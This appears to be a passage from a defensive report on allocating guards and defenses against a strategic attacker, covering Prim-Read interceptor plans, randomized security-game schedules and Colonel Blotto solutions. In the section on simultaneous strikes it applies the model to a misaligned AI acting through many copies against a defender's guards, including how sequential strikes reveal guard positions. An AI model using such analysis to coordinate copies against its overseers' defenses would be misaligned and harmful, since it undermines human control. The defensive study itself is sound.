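With the e^(−*x*) curve, the leveled plan is still best if the attacker makes two, three or even five strikes, as long as he strikes no target twice. With other curves, it may not be. If an attacker hits both sites in the accident example, the leveled plan loses 80 and the accident plan only 60. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* likewise finds that defenders suffer higher losses if they expect an attack on one target when several may be attacked.

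The problem is harder when the attacker can send several units at the same target. Dantzig's algorithm, which assumes that the attacker sees the defenses, requires the defender to know how many units the attacker has. To see why that number matters, suppose that each defense unit stops one attacking unit, that any attacking unit that gets through destroys the target, and that the defender has five units for the five targets.

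| Defense units at the targets worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10 | Loss to 1 attacking unit | Loss to 2 | Loss to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 60 | 70 |

Each plan is the best against one size of attack and poor against another. A defender who doesn't know the size needs a different goal, commonly to limit how much the attacker can destroy per weapon. W. T. Read proposed a way to do this in a 1958 report for Bell Telephone Laboratories, and R. C. Prim seems to have done much of the mathematics behind it. Karr (1981) worked out when these Prim-Read deployments are the best available in *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons*.

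In Karr's model, missiles arrive at a target one after another, and the defender must decide how many interceptors to use on each without knowing how many more will follow. Each interceptor misses with probability *q*, so *n* interceptors all miss with probability *q*ⁿ. A missile that gets through destroys the target. The number of missiles that makes destruction certain is called the target's price, *p*. A Prim-Read deployment gives each of those *p* missiles the same chance, 1/*p*, of being the one that destroys the target.

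The first missile must therefore get through with probability 1/*p*. The second matters only if the first has failed, which happens with probability (*p* − 1)/*p*, so it must get through with probability 1/(*p* − 1). Continuing in this way, missile number *i* needs

log(*p* − *i* + 1)/log(1/*q*) interceptors.

For a price of 5 and interceptors that miss half the time, this gives 2.32, 2.00, 1.58, 1.00 and 0 interceptors for the five missiles in order of arrival, or 6.91 in total. If the defender divided the same 6.91 equally among the five missiles, a single missile would destroy the target 38% of the time, compared with 20% under Prim-Read. Against all five, the target would have a 9% chance of surviving with the equal division and none under Prim-Read. A defender who uses Prim-Read gives up that small chance in return for much better protection against small attacks.

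With several targets, the prices should be proportional to the values. In the five-target example, setting prices of 5, 3 and 2 for the top three targets requires about 10.5 interceptors. Each missile then destroys 20 points of value on average, whichever of the three it attacks, and the best undefended target is also worth 20. An attacker can therefore expect to destroy 80 points with four missiles or 200 with ten. Knowing the plan doesn't help him. Karr proved that no other deployment with the same number of interceptors has as low a maximum loss per missile.

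When the number of missiles needed to destroy each target is proportional to its value, a target worth twice as much needs more than twice as many interceptors. The target worth 100 gets 66% of the interceptors, although it has half of the protected value. Karr shows the same effect with 29 American metropolitan regions, valued by population. With interceptors that miss 80% of the time, New York gets 2,356 of the 9,558 interceptors, instead of the 1,648 it would get in a proportional division. The smallest defended regions get 48 each instead of 98. Against an attack of 211 missiles, the Prim-Read deployment loses 211 points of value and the proportional one loses at least 408.

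These deployments are not always best. A defender who knows that any attack will be large wastes interceptors by preparing for small ones. Karr shows that another deployment with the same number of interceptors does better when an attack is big enough to destroy all the defended targets and some, but not all, of the undefended ones.

Some of Karr's results also assume, without proof, that defended targets should stay more attractive than undefended ones until the attacker has destroyed them, so that he uses up his weapons there. The third plan in the table for Dantzig's problem violates this principle. An attacker with three units takes the three undefended targets and leaves the defended ones alone, yet this plan loses less than any other. Karr himself says the principle would be more convincing if it could be derived.

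Prim-Read deployments also rely on weapons being scarce. Raising the number of attempts a target requires from one to five is a serious obstacle to an attacker with ten missiles, but it would do little against one that needs almost no resources for each attempt, which may be true of some software attacks.

### Fixed costs and protection in large units

Zhuang and Bier call diminishing returns crucial to their analysis, and note that this assumption may fail when defenses need some minimum investment before they become highly cost-effective. For example, a site may need a perimeter or a control room before its first guard is useful. Karr gives the example of radar, which may cost so much that low-value targets are not worth defending.

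The defender can still find the best plan by choosing a level of loss, working out the cheapest way to bring the loss from every target worth more than that down to the level, and adding up the cost. The best plan is the one that reaches the lowest level the budget covers. This method works for any kind of cost, but adding money a little at a time does not find the best plan. The defended targets are always the most valuable ones (to the attacker, if the two sides value them differently), because an undefended target already exposes the defender to losing its full value, so protecting anything worth less would not help.

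Suppose each of the five targets needs 0.5 units of money before any further spending has an effect. With a budget of 2, defending three targets would take 1.5 in fixed costs. The remaining 0.5 would all go to the top target, leaving a worst loss of 60.7. Defending only two targets reduces the worst loss to 47.0, so the target worth 40 loses its protection. The fixed costs have raised the cut-off from 31.9 to 47.0.

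Fixed costs also create budget ranges in which extra spending doesn't reduce the worst loss. At a budget of 2.32, the losses at the top two targets have fallen to 40, the same as at the third. Reducing the worst loss further requires paying the third target's fixed cost, so it stays at 40 until the budget reaches 2.82. A defender who tested only small increases from 2.32 would wrongly conclude that more spending could not help.

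Protection that comes in large units causes a similar loss. If the units are identical, the defender should give each one in turn to whichever target is then most exposed. With the e^(−*x*) curve and a budget of 2, the worst loss is 31.9 if the defender can divide the budget freely, 36.8 with four units of 0.5, 40 with two units of 1, and 60 with a single unit of 2. Rounding up to whole interceptors also raises the Prim-Read deployment from 6.91 to 8.

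When the defender has one large unit, the attacker does so well because he can see where it is. If the defender can move the unit and hide its position, random placement becomes worthwhile again.

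## Randomizing guards that are too few to cover every target

When the defender can move its guards and hide each day's positions, it needs to choose odds that leave the attacker no good strike.

### The best odds

Suppose the defender has *m* identical guards, any of them can stand at any target, and a guard always stops an attack. The attacker makes one strike. At a target worth *v* with coverage *c*, he can expect to gain *v* × (1 − *c*). As with a divisible budget, the defender should make the *k* targets in the attack set equally attractive. If *V* is the expected loss they share, each needs

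coverage = 1 − *V*/*v*.

These coverages must add up to *m*, the number of guards, so

*V* = (*k* − *m*)/(sum of 1/*v* over the *k* targets).

For the five targets worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10 and a single guard, the formula gives 37.5 with two targets in the attack set, 38.7 with three, 29.5 with four and 19.8 with five. The right answer is the largest, 38.7, because the guard cannot hold the attacker's gain to any of the lower figures. With only two targets covered, the attacker would strike the target worth 40 and gain 40. With four, the target worth 20 would need negative coverage.

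| Target value | Coverage | Expected loss if struck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 38.7 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best of the three simple rules tried earlier, which divided the guard's time in proportion to value, lost 56.5. The exact coverages are 19/31, 11/31 and 1/31, so in a 31-day month the guard spends an average of 19 days at the top target, 11 at the next and one at the third. The defender should still choose each day's position at random, independently of the other days. If it shuffled a fixed list of 31 days instead, an attacker who had watched the first 30 would know where the guard would be on the last.

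A second guard lowers the loss from 38.7 to 19.7, a third lowers it to 9.9, and a fourth to 5.0. The target worth 20 is not covered at all until there is a second guard, and the target worth 10 is not covered until there is a third.

### Building the attack set one target at a time

Trying every possible *k* works for identical guards who never fail. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a more general method, ORIGAMI. It also handles cases where the attacker gains something even at a guarded target, and that gain can differ between targets.

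ORIGAMI levels the targets in the same way as a divisible budget, with coverage in place of money. With one guard, the steps are:

| Step | Coverage at 100 | Coverage at 60 | Coverage at 40 | Guard time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the top target down to 60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bring the top two down to 40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Divide what is left among all three | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0 |

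Bringing the expected loss at all three targets down to 20 would take another 1.03 guards, and the defender has only 0.07 left, so the attack set stops growing. The defender must split this remainder so that the expected losses at the three targets stay equal. A given amount of guard time removes more expected loss at a more valuable target, so the less valuable targets need more of it. The shares are in the proportions 1/100, 1/60 and 1/40, which gives nearly half of the remainder to the target worth 40.

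The method also stops if a target reaches full coverage. If a guard at the top target stops only half of the attacks there, the attacker can always expect at least 50 from it, however many guards the defender has. One guard holds the loss to 54.5 and a second lowers it to 50, but a third doesn't lower it further. To do that, the defender would need better guards at that target or some way to reduce the damage there.

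Kiekintveld and colleagues' proof rests on two facts. Guarding a target outside the attack set changes nothing, because the attacker was not going to strike it. Adding a target to the attack set can't hurt the defender, as long as the defender nudges the attacker toward the target the defender minds losing least.

Earlier methods were slow because they listed every way of assigning guards to targets. At Los Angeles International Airport, dog teams could be assigned to terminals in about 800 ways, few enough for a computer to handle. But ten guards can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. Kiekintveld and colleagues instead stored only one coverage figure per target. The running time of their ORIGAMI algorithm grows with the square of the number of targets. In *Designing the Game to Play*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018) sped it up further by searching for the size of the attack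 set instead of growing the set step by step.

### From odds to a daily roster

A defender with several guards can't toss a separate coin for each target, because on some days it would need more guards than it has. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that a workable random roster always exists if the coverage probabilities add up to the number of guards and none exceeds 1.

One way to build the random schedule is to lay the coverages end to end along a line. With two guards, the targets worth 100, 60, 40 and 20 need coverages of 0.80, 0.67, 0.51 and 0.02, which fill a line of length 2. Each day, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1, places one guard at the target whose stretch of the line contains that number, and places the other at the target whose stretch contains the point one unit further along. The guards then stand at the targets worth 100 and 60 on 48% of days, at 100 and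 40 on 33%, at 60 and 40 on 18%, and at 60 and 20 on 2%, which gives each target the coverage it needs.

Constraints on the guards' movements can make some coverage probabilities impossible to achieve. An air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, so one assignment covers at least two flights. Kiekintveld and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard, who can cover either the first and second or the second and third. No roster can cover the first and third half the time each while leaving the second unguarded.

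Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proves that the set of possible guard assignments determines how hard it is to find the best way to randomize among them. If the defender could quickly find the best single assignment when the probability of attack at every target is known, then the defender can also quickly find the best probabilities for using each assignment against a calculating attacker. If the first problem is hard, so is the second.

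### Where the attacker strikes

If the attacker sees the odds before he strikes, all three targets in the attack set are equally good for him. When both sides choose at the same time, equilibrium requires particular probabilities of attack. As in the case with two targets, the most valuable one has the lowest:

| Target value | Coverage | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
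| 60 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of attack on each target in the attack set is proportional to 1/*v*. Korzhyk and colleagues prove a general version, in which this probability is inversely proportional to the loss that a guard at the target would prevent in an attack. Otherwise, a guard would prevent more loss on average at one target than at another, and the defender would move the guard there. At the probabilities in the table, a guard at any of the three targets prevents an average loss of 19.4, so the defender has no reason to change how often each is guarded.

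If the attacker instead struck each of the three targets with probability proportional to its value, a defender who knew this could keep the guard at the most valuable target and limit the attacker's average gain to 26.

The right *k* is the one that gives the largest *V*, because the attacker can choose any *k* and will pick the one that gains him the most. If he strikes the top *k* targets with probabilities proportional to 1/*v*, he is guaranteed at least (*k* − *m*)/(sum of 1/*v*), wherever the guards are.

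With one guard, the attacker concentrates on the high-value group and never strikes the targets worth 20 and 10. Only about one in ten of his successful attacks hits the top target, because the guard is so often there. A stronger defense shifts his strikes toward less valuable targets. With two guards, the target worth 20 receives 49% of the strikes, and the top target's share falls to 10%. Human attackers don't always follow the rule, however, so a defender shouldn't count on this pattern.

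Stocks or spare equipment can lower a target's value, and the same figures show where this would help most. Taking one point off a target's value reduces the defender's expected loss by the probability of a successful attack there, which is 0.47 at the target worth 40 but only 0.07 at the target worth 100. A small reduction is therefore about six times as useful at the less valuable target. Reductions there stop helping once its value falls to 37.5, because the attacker then stops considering it.

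Shi and colleagues study a defender who can change what the attacker stands to gain or lose at each target, for example by imposing heavier fines in some parts of a wildlife reserve or making a computer look more valuable than it is. If the budget is small and changes cost the same at every target, the defender never needs to alter more than two targets: the one it would prefer the attacker to strike and one other.

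### Dresher's game

The same odds also solve a problem in which both sides can divide their forces. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, described a version in *Games of Strategy* (1961) in which each defending unit at a target cancels one attacking unit, and each attacking unit that gets through does damage equal to the target's value.

Suppose each side has ten units. The defender should send 6.1 to the target worth 100, 3.5 to the target worth 60 and 0.3 to the target worth 40. These are the single guard's coverages multiplied by ten. If the attacker sends all ten units to the top target, 3.9 get through and do 387 points of damage. Sending them all to either of the other two also does 387 points, because more units get through but each does less damage.

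The attacker would do less damage by dividing his force, because defenders stop the first units to arrive at each target, and he would lose those units at more than one target. If he sent five units to each of the top two targets, the defenders at the top target would stop all five, and only 1.5 would get through at the other, causing 87 points of damage.

The attacker should therefore send everything to one target, chosen at random, because a defender who knew the choice would put all ten units there and lose nothing. His best probabilities are again 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48. The defender doesn't need to randomize or hide its allocation, because its force is already spread in the right proportions. A defender with *D* units facing an attacker with *A* units is in the same position as one with *D*/*A* guards, and the expected damage is *A* × *V*.

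*An attack‐defense game with matrix strategies* (Cohen, 1966) extended this type of game to sides with several kinds of forces, using what it calls Dresher's "No Soft-Spot" principle. The name fits the ten-unit example, where no target offers the attacker more than 387. The proofs in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) also use an attacker who puts all his effort into one random choice, in this case a type of attack. This "best-shot" attacker sometimes stays out altogether.

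### A hazard that does not choose

The guard splits time among three targets only because the attacker would exploit a fixed position, which an accident can't do. If a fire is equally likely at each of the five targets and a guard would put it out, the guard should always stay at the most valuable target. If the probabilities differ, the guard should stay wherever probability times value is highest.

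A defender guarding against accidents also does best to concentrate protection when the budget is divisible and each unit spent at a site reduces the loss there by a fixed amount. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012) prove in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* that in this case, with one type of resource, an optimal plan exists in which at most one site is partly protected and every other site gets either full protection or none.

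A defender often has to prepare for both threats with the same guards:

| Plan for one guard | Expected loss from a random accident | Expected loss from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the top target | 26.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 at the top three | 29.2 | 38.7 |

A defender who prepares for an attacker loses an extra 3.2 if an accident happens instead, while one who prepares for an accident loses an extra 21.3 if an attacker strikes. The defender should therefore spread the guard's time even if an attack is much less likely than an accident. Suppose one incident is coming, either an accident or a strike by an attacker who knows the odds. If the probability of an attack is below about 12%, the guard should stay at the top target. Between 12% and 30%, the guard should spend two thirds of the time there and one third at the target worth 60. Above 30%, the defender should use the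 full plan against an attacker.

In Golany and colleagues' model, a defender with one type of resource never has to take protection away from a site when it gets more of that resource, but a defender with two types may have to. In their example, attacks on two sites would cause losses of 2 and 1. The defender has one unit of the first resource, which removes 1 from the loss at the first site or 0.6 at the second. It puts the unit at the first site, leaving a loss of 1 at each. It then acquires two units of another resource, each of which removes 0.8 at the first site but only 0.2 at the second. The defender does best by putting both new units at the first site and moving the old one to the second, which leaves a loss of 0.4 at each. If the old unit stayed where it was, the larger loss would be at least 0.68. A defender who adds cameras to a guarded site should therefore reconsider where to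 post the guards.

### Several strikes at once

An attacker who can strike several targets on the same day does more damage, but the defender's best plan changes less than one might expect. The table assumes one guard and an attacker who strikes each target at most once. The last column gives the loss if the attacker can see the guard. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) also assumes this, and its attacker destroys the most valuable undefended assets.

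| Strikes | Coverage at 100, 60 and 40 | Minimum expected loss | Loss if the attacker sees the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61, 0.35, 0.03 | 38.7 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.35, 0.03 | 77.4 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 108 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 124 | 130 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 130 | 130 |

With two strikes, the guard's odds stay the same and the loss exactly doubles. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this holds as long as doubling the attack probabilities doesn't push any of them above 1. Here the highest rises from 0.48 to 0.97. With three strikes, the target worth 40 would need an attack probability of 1.45, which is impossible, so the attacker strikes it every time and uses his remaining strikes on other targets, including the one worth 20.

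As the number of strikes rises, the guard moves toward the top target because the attacker has less choice about what to hit. An attacker with only one strike will avoid a heavily guarded target, so guarding the top target too heavily just sends him to the next one. If he strikes every target, the guard should stand where there is most to save. With five strikes, the best plan is the same as against a random accident, and keeping the guard's location secret achieves nothing.

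This matters because a misaligned AI could act through many copies of itself. If the copies could reach every target at once, the defender should stop randomizing and put its guards permanently at the most valuable targets. Having more copies than targets would make no difference in this model, because a second strike on the same target adds no damage. But software copies don't automatically give an AI access to five well-separated sites, and a defender may not know whether to expect one strike or five. If it plans for one and faces five, it loses 146 points instead of the 130 it would have lost with the right plan. If it plans for five and faces one, it loses 60 instead of 38.7. Planning for one strike is the smaller mistake here, both in points and as a proportion of the loss.

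When copies strike one after another, each strike reveals something about where the guard is. If the guard can't move between two strikes, the attacker should hit the target worth 60 first. If the guard is there, the top target is open, and he hits it next. If not, the guard is almost certainly at the top target, so he hits the target worth 40. Against the plan that limits two simultaneous strikes to 77.4, he can expect 98.7, nearly as much as if he had seen the guard's position from the start. The defender can get back to 77.4 by drawing a new position at random after every strike, if the guard can move fast enough.

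### When the defender need not know whether the attacker is watching

A defender often can't tell whether the attacker has studied how likely each target is to be guarded. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender usually doesn't need to know this to choose the odds, provided the attacker strikes once and any guard can cover any single target. In that case, the best odds to announce are also equilibrium odds for the game in which both sides choose at once, even if they value the targets differently. Except in special cases, only one set of odds is both.

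The defender's loss can still depend on whether the attacker knows the odds that each target is guarded. Suppose again that the defender values the five targets at 100, 40, 70, 20 and 10, while the attacker's values are unchanged. The coverages of the first three targets remain 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03, since they depend only on the attacker's values. If the attacker knows these odds, the defender can nudge him toward the second target and lose only 25.8 on average. If both sides choose at once, the attack probabilities depend on the defender's values, and the attacker strikes the three targets with probabilities 0.20, 0.51 and 0.29. The defender then loses 40.6 on average with the same coverages, and so should want the attacker to learn the odds.

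The result can fail if a guard's assignments come in fixed groups. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker would only attack target 1 or 2, and the defender would much rather he attacked target 1. If the attacker isn't watching, the guard should always cover targets 1 and 2. If he is watching, the guard should spend half the time at targets 3 and 4, because always covering the first two would make target 2 more attractive to him than target 1. The defender's payoff is 9.5 with the announced half-and-half plan and −2 when both sides choose at once.

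Such conflicts seem to be uncommon when the attacker strikes only once. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When guards covered groups of two or three targets, the best announced plan failed to be an equilibrium plan in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of possible groups grew. Air marshals mostly fly pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from, so the conflict is probably rare for them.

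With two or three strikes, the conflict was much more common, even if guards could cover any single target. One cause is that the defender may badly want the attacker to avoid a target where a guard would do little good during an attack. Posting a guard there may deter a strike if the attacker knows about it, but otherwise the guard would be more useful elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, such a target gets two thirds of the guard's time if the attacker knows the odds and none if he doesn't.

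These problems don't arise in zero-sum games, so the plans in the table of several strikes hold whether or not the attacker knows the odds. For other games, Korzhyk and colleagues suggest assigning a probability that the attacker can observe the odds, but they leave open what a defender should do without a good estimate of it.

### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to place checkpoints and dog patrols, according to An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*. The airport's eight terminals differ in size, passenger numbers and mix of domestic and international flights, so their values as targets differ too.

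For the checkpoints, ARMOR treats each road as a target and chooses random combinations of roads. It also allows for several types of attacker with different abilities and preferences, which ORIGAMI can't handle. ARMOR therefore uses a slower program called DOBSS, which is practical because the airport's problem is small. Any checkpoint or dog team can cover a single road or terminal, so Korzhyk and colleagues' result suggests that the police needn't worry much about whether an attacker has been watching, at least if he strikes only once.

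The Federal Air Marshal Service had a much larger scheduling problem, since US airlines operated about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day in 2009. In October of that year, the service began using a related system, IRIS, to schedule marshals on international flights. This required a faster program that could handle marshals' round trips. The US Coast Guard later adopted another system, PROTECT, for patrols in Boston, New York and other ports.

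People who draw up schedules by hand tend to fall into patterns, and these systems solve that problem. The systems' long use shows that police and other agencies can work with randomized schedules, but it is much weaker evidence that the schedules prevent attacks. An and Tambe note that attacks on infrastructure of this kind are rare and that a defender may keep the same odds for months, so there is little data on whether different odds would have worked better.

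## Allocating forces when both sides spread them

An attacker with enough force can attack several targets at once. In the Colonel Blotto game, the attacker and defender secretly divide fixed forces among the targets, and whichever side assigns more force to a target wins it. Unused force is worth nothing to either side. In the example used from here on, the five targets are worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10. The defender has 100 units of force and the attacker has 50, and both can divide their units as finely as they like.

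### Why fixed allocations fail

Suppose the defender always divides its force in proportion to value, putting 43.5 units at the most valuable target and 4.3 at the least valuable. An attacker who works this out can send slightly more than that to each of these two targets, using about 48 of his 50 units to win 110 of the 230 points. The best fixed allocation puts 50 units at each of the top two targets, which the attacker can't exceed, and leaves the other three undefended, for a loss of 70. The defender can hold the average loss to 57.5 by randomizing its allocation.

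A fixed plan is even worse for the attacker. A defender who knew it could outnumber him everywhere, and he would win nothing.

Even when both sides have equal forces and all targets have equal value, no pair of fixed allocations is stable. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) describes the best reply to any fixed allocation: concede one target where the opponent has placed some force, and use the force saved to beat him narrowly at all the others. The opponent would then want to change his own allocation. Each side wants to barely win or badly lose every target, as *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) puts it, because any other result wastes force.

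### The General Lotto solution

Randomizing is difficult in a Blotto game because the amounts sent to the targets must add up to the same total every time. The General Lotto game requires this only on average, so each target can be solved almost separately. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, give the complete solution. They treat each target as an auction in which both sides pay their bids, whoever wins. For each side, using a unit of force at one target means giving up what it could have won elsewhere, and this forgone gain is the same at every target.

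Let *a* be this price for the attacker, in points per unit. If he sends *y* units to a target worth *v*, his net gain is

*v* × (chance that the defender sent less than *y*) − *a* × *y*.

The attacker is the weaker side and sometimes sends nothing, for a net gain of zero. Every other amount he uses must also give him zero, or he would change how often he uses it. Therefore

chance that the defender sent less than *y* = *a* × *y*/*v*.

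This chance rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so the defender's force is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a ceiling of *v*/*a*, which is proportional to the target's value. The average force is half the ceiling. If the defender has *D* units and the targets are worth *V* in total, the averages add up to *D* when *a* = *V*/(2*D*). In the example, *a* is 230/200 = 1.15 points per unit, so the ceiling on the top target is 100/1.15, or about 87 units.

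The same reasoning applies to the attacker. The defender uses every amount up to the ceiling, so all of these amounts must work equally well for the defender. This requires that when the attacker sends any force to a target, every amount up to the same ceiling is equally likely. A unit of defense must also save the same amount at every target. It saves *a* multiplied by the chance of an attack, so the attacker must attack every target with the same probability. If he always attacked every target, he would need 100 units on average. He has 50, so he sends nothing to each target half the time. In general, with *A* units, he sends nothing to a given target with probability 1 − *A*/*D* and wins *V* × *A*/(2*D*) on average.

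| Target value | Ceiling for both sides | Defender's average force | Attacker's average force | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.0 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 25 |
| 60 | 52.2 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 15 |
| 40 | 34.8 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The attacker strikes each target half the time and wins half of those contests, so he takes a quarter of the total value, or 57.5 points.

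Neither side can improve on its plan. Against the defender's plan, each attacking unit wins at most 1.15 points wherever it goes, so 50 units can't win more than 57.5. Against the attacker's plan, the targets he attacks are worth 115 points on average, and each of the 100 defending units saves at most 0.575 points, so he always wins at least 57.5. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) uses the same two bounds.

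In this plan, the expected loss and the average force at each target are both proportional to its value, whereas plans for an attacker with a single strike equalize the expected loss across the best-defended targets. The defender still has to randomize, because fixing the force at each target at its average would lose 110.

### When the budget must hold every time

A defender with exactly 100 units must draw five random amounts that always add up to 100. If the defender drew each amount independently, the total would typically miss 100 by about 30 units and could reach 200. Researchers have worked for a century on when a side can keep to its budget and still draw each site's amount with the General Lotto probabilities. With many targets, the independent errors largely cancel, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues call General Lotto a good approximation to Blotto in that case but a poor one with few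 targets.

Gross and Wagner solved the game for two targets in 1950, for any values and any forces. With only two targets, a side that adds force to one must take it from the other, and the results differ considerably from those of General Lotto. *The Division of Assets in Multiagent Systems* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) gives the solution for two equally valuable targets, in which the weaker side's winnings rise in steps as its force grows. For example, if the weaker side has 60 units against 100, it can send all 60 to one target at random. The stronger side can put more than 60 at only one target, so the weaker side wins a target half the time. It wins just as often with 55 or 65 units, but with 70 it wins two thirds of a target on average.

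According to Paarporn and Marden's survey *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), this two-target solution remained the state of the art for more than fifty years. In 2006, Brian Roberson solved the game for three or more equally valuable targets and unequal forces. With *n* targets, the results match General Lotto as long as the weaker side has at least 2/*n* of the stronger side's force. For five equal targets and a defender with 100 units, they match if the attacker has at least 40. With fewer than 40, the attacker wins a smaller share than in General Lotto, because he can't concentrate his force any further. With fewer than 20, he wins nothing, since the defender can outnumber him at every target.

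The problem is harder when both the targets' values and the two sides' forces are unequal. *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game* (Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, 2014) solves it for cases with at least three targets of each value, or more if the forces are very unequal. With 100 units against 50, there must be at least five of each. Each side divides its force among groups of equally valuable targets in proportion to each group's total value, then randomizes within each group using Roberson's method. The attacker's share of the total value is the same as if all the targets were equally valuable.

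When the two sides have equal forces, some solutions allow every target to have a different value. Kovenock and Roberson describe solutions by Gross in 1950 and Laslier in 2002, which sort the targets into three groups and draw a triangle whose side lengths are the groups' total values. Thomas published a method in 2018 that instead uses a polygon with one side per target. These methods don't cover every set of values. For instance, the triangle is impossible if one target is worth more than all the others combined.

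Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, found the exact condition for targets that both sides value equally. Both sides can play the General Lotto odds within a fixed budget if, and only if,

top target's share of the total value ≤ (weaker side's force)/(2 × stronger side's force).

The five targets fail this test because the top one has 43% of the total value and the limit is 25%. The General Lotto strategy sometimes requires the attacker to send as many as 87 units to the top target, and he has only 50. The original five would pass if he had at least 87. Targets worth 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16 would pass with the same forces, so unequal values alone don't cause the failure.

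### What the defender can still guarantee

The defender's half of the solution still works, because no ceiling is above its 100 units. The triangle shows how to draw the amounts:

1. Draw a triangle with sides of 100, 60 and 70, where the last side stands for the three least valuable targets together, and draw the largest circle that fits inside it.
2. Pick a random point on the surface of a sphere with the same center and radius as the circle, and project it straight down onto the triangle.
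3. Multiply the point's distance from each side by the length of that side. The three products always add up to twice the triangle's area, so the defender can divide its 100 units in these proportions.
4. Split the third group's share among its targets in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

The point's distance from each side is equally likely to be anything between zero and the circle's diameter, which gives every target exactly the required odds. The defender can therefore hold its expected loss to 57.5 against any attack, even if the attacker knows the method.

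The attacker can't quite match this with a fixed budget, but he can come close by never sending more than 50 units to one target:

| Target value | Attacker's ceiling | Chance that he comes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 37.5% |
| 60 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 40 | 39.0 | 73% |
| 20 | 19.5 | 73% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 73% |

These amounts have an average total of 50, and no ceiling is above 50, so Perchet and colleagues' results imply that the attacker can draw them so that they always add up to exactly 50. The targets he attacks have a combined value of 126.2 points on average. Each defending unit saves at most 0.75 points on average wherever it goes, so 100 units save at most 75, and he wins at least 51.2 on average.

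The defender's expected loss in the Blotto game is therefore between 51.2 and 57.5. The fixed budget reduces the attacker's winnings by at most about a ninth compared with General Lotto. The simple formula is a safe estimate of the defender's loss here, and the plan behind it is close to the best possible.

All of this assumes that one person or program draws the amounts for every target. Paarporn and colleagues studied two commanders who share a force and independently randomize their allocations to the same two targets. In their numerical example, a team with 36 units faced an enemy with 50. Splitting the team's force 15 and 21 between the commanders worked as well as giving it all to one, but splitting it 10 and 26 did worse. They proved that a more even split can be better in a wide range of cases, so partial centralization may not help a defender who can't fully centralize the draw.

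### When the two sides value targets differently

Kovenock and Roberson's General Lotto solution also covers targets that the two sides value differently. Suppose again that the two sides disagree about the second and third targets. As before, the defender's plan depends only on the attacker's values, so it doesn't change. The attacker's plan does:

| Value to the attacker | Value to the defender | Chance that the attacker comes |
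|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 47% |
| 60 | 40 | 71% |
| 40 | 70 | 27% |
| 20 | 20 | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | 47% |

As in the game with one guard, the attacker less often attacks the target that the defender especially wants to keep. On average, the defender loses 54.5 points by its own values, and the attacker gains 57.5 points by its own.

This example has only one equilibrium, but larger disagreements can produce several. In one of Kovenock and Roberson's examples, the two sides have equal forces and agree about targets that make up a tenth of the total value. At each remaining target, one side's value is nine times the other's, and each side places the higher value on half of these targets. The game has five equilibria, and depending on which one they reach, a side can expect from 54% to 93% of the value it sees in the targets. When one side gets 54%, the other gets 93%. Neither side can then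 work out its best plan from the forces and values alone. Kovenock and Roberson show that small changes to the numbers don't remove this problem.

Fixed allocations can also be stable when the two sides value the targets differently. If the sides have equal forces and each cares mostly about a different target, each can put its whole force at its favorite and keep it. Neither gains by moving any of its force, because the other side's whole force is at the other target. *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games* (2012) works out which values allow equilibria of this kind. These equilibria are of little use to a defender whose attacker wants the same targets.

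### Which assumptions leave low-value targets bare

The General Lotto plan has no cut-off. Kovenock and Roberson prove that in every equilibrium, both sides send some force on average to every target, even if they value the targets differently. If neither side sent anything to the target worth 10, the attacker could win all 10 points by moving a tiny force there from another target. The smaller that force, the less he would lose elsewhere. The defender would in turn need little force to contest it, so both sides end up sending something.

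An attacker with a single strike has no such option, because hitting the target worth 10 would cost him his only chance at a better one. That is why the earlier models left the least valuable targets undefended. The best plans for the five targets under different assumptions are:

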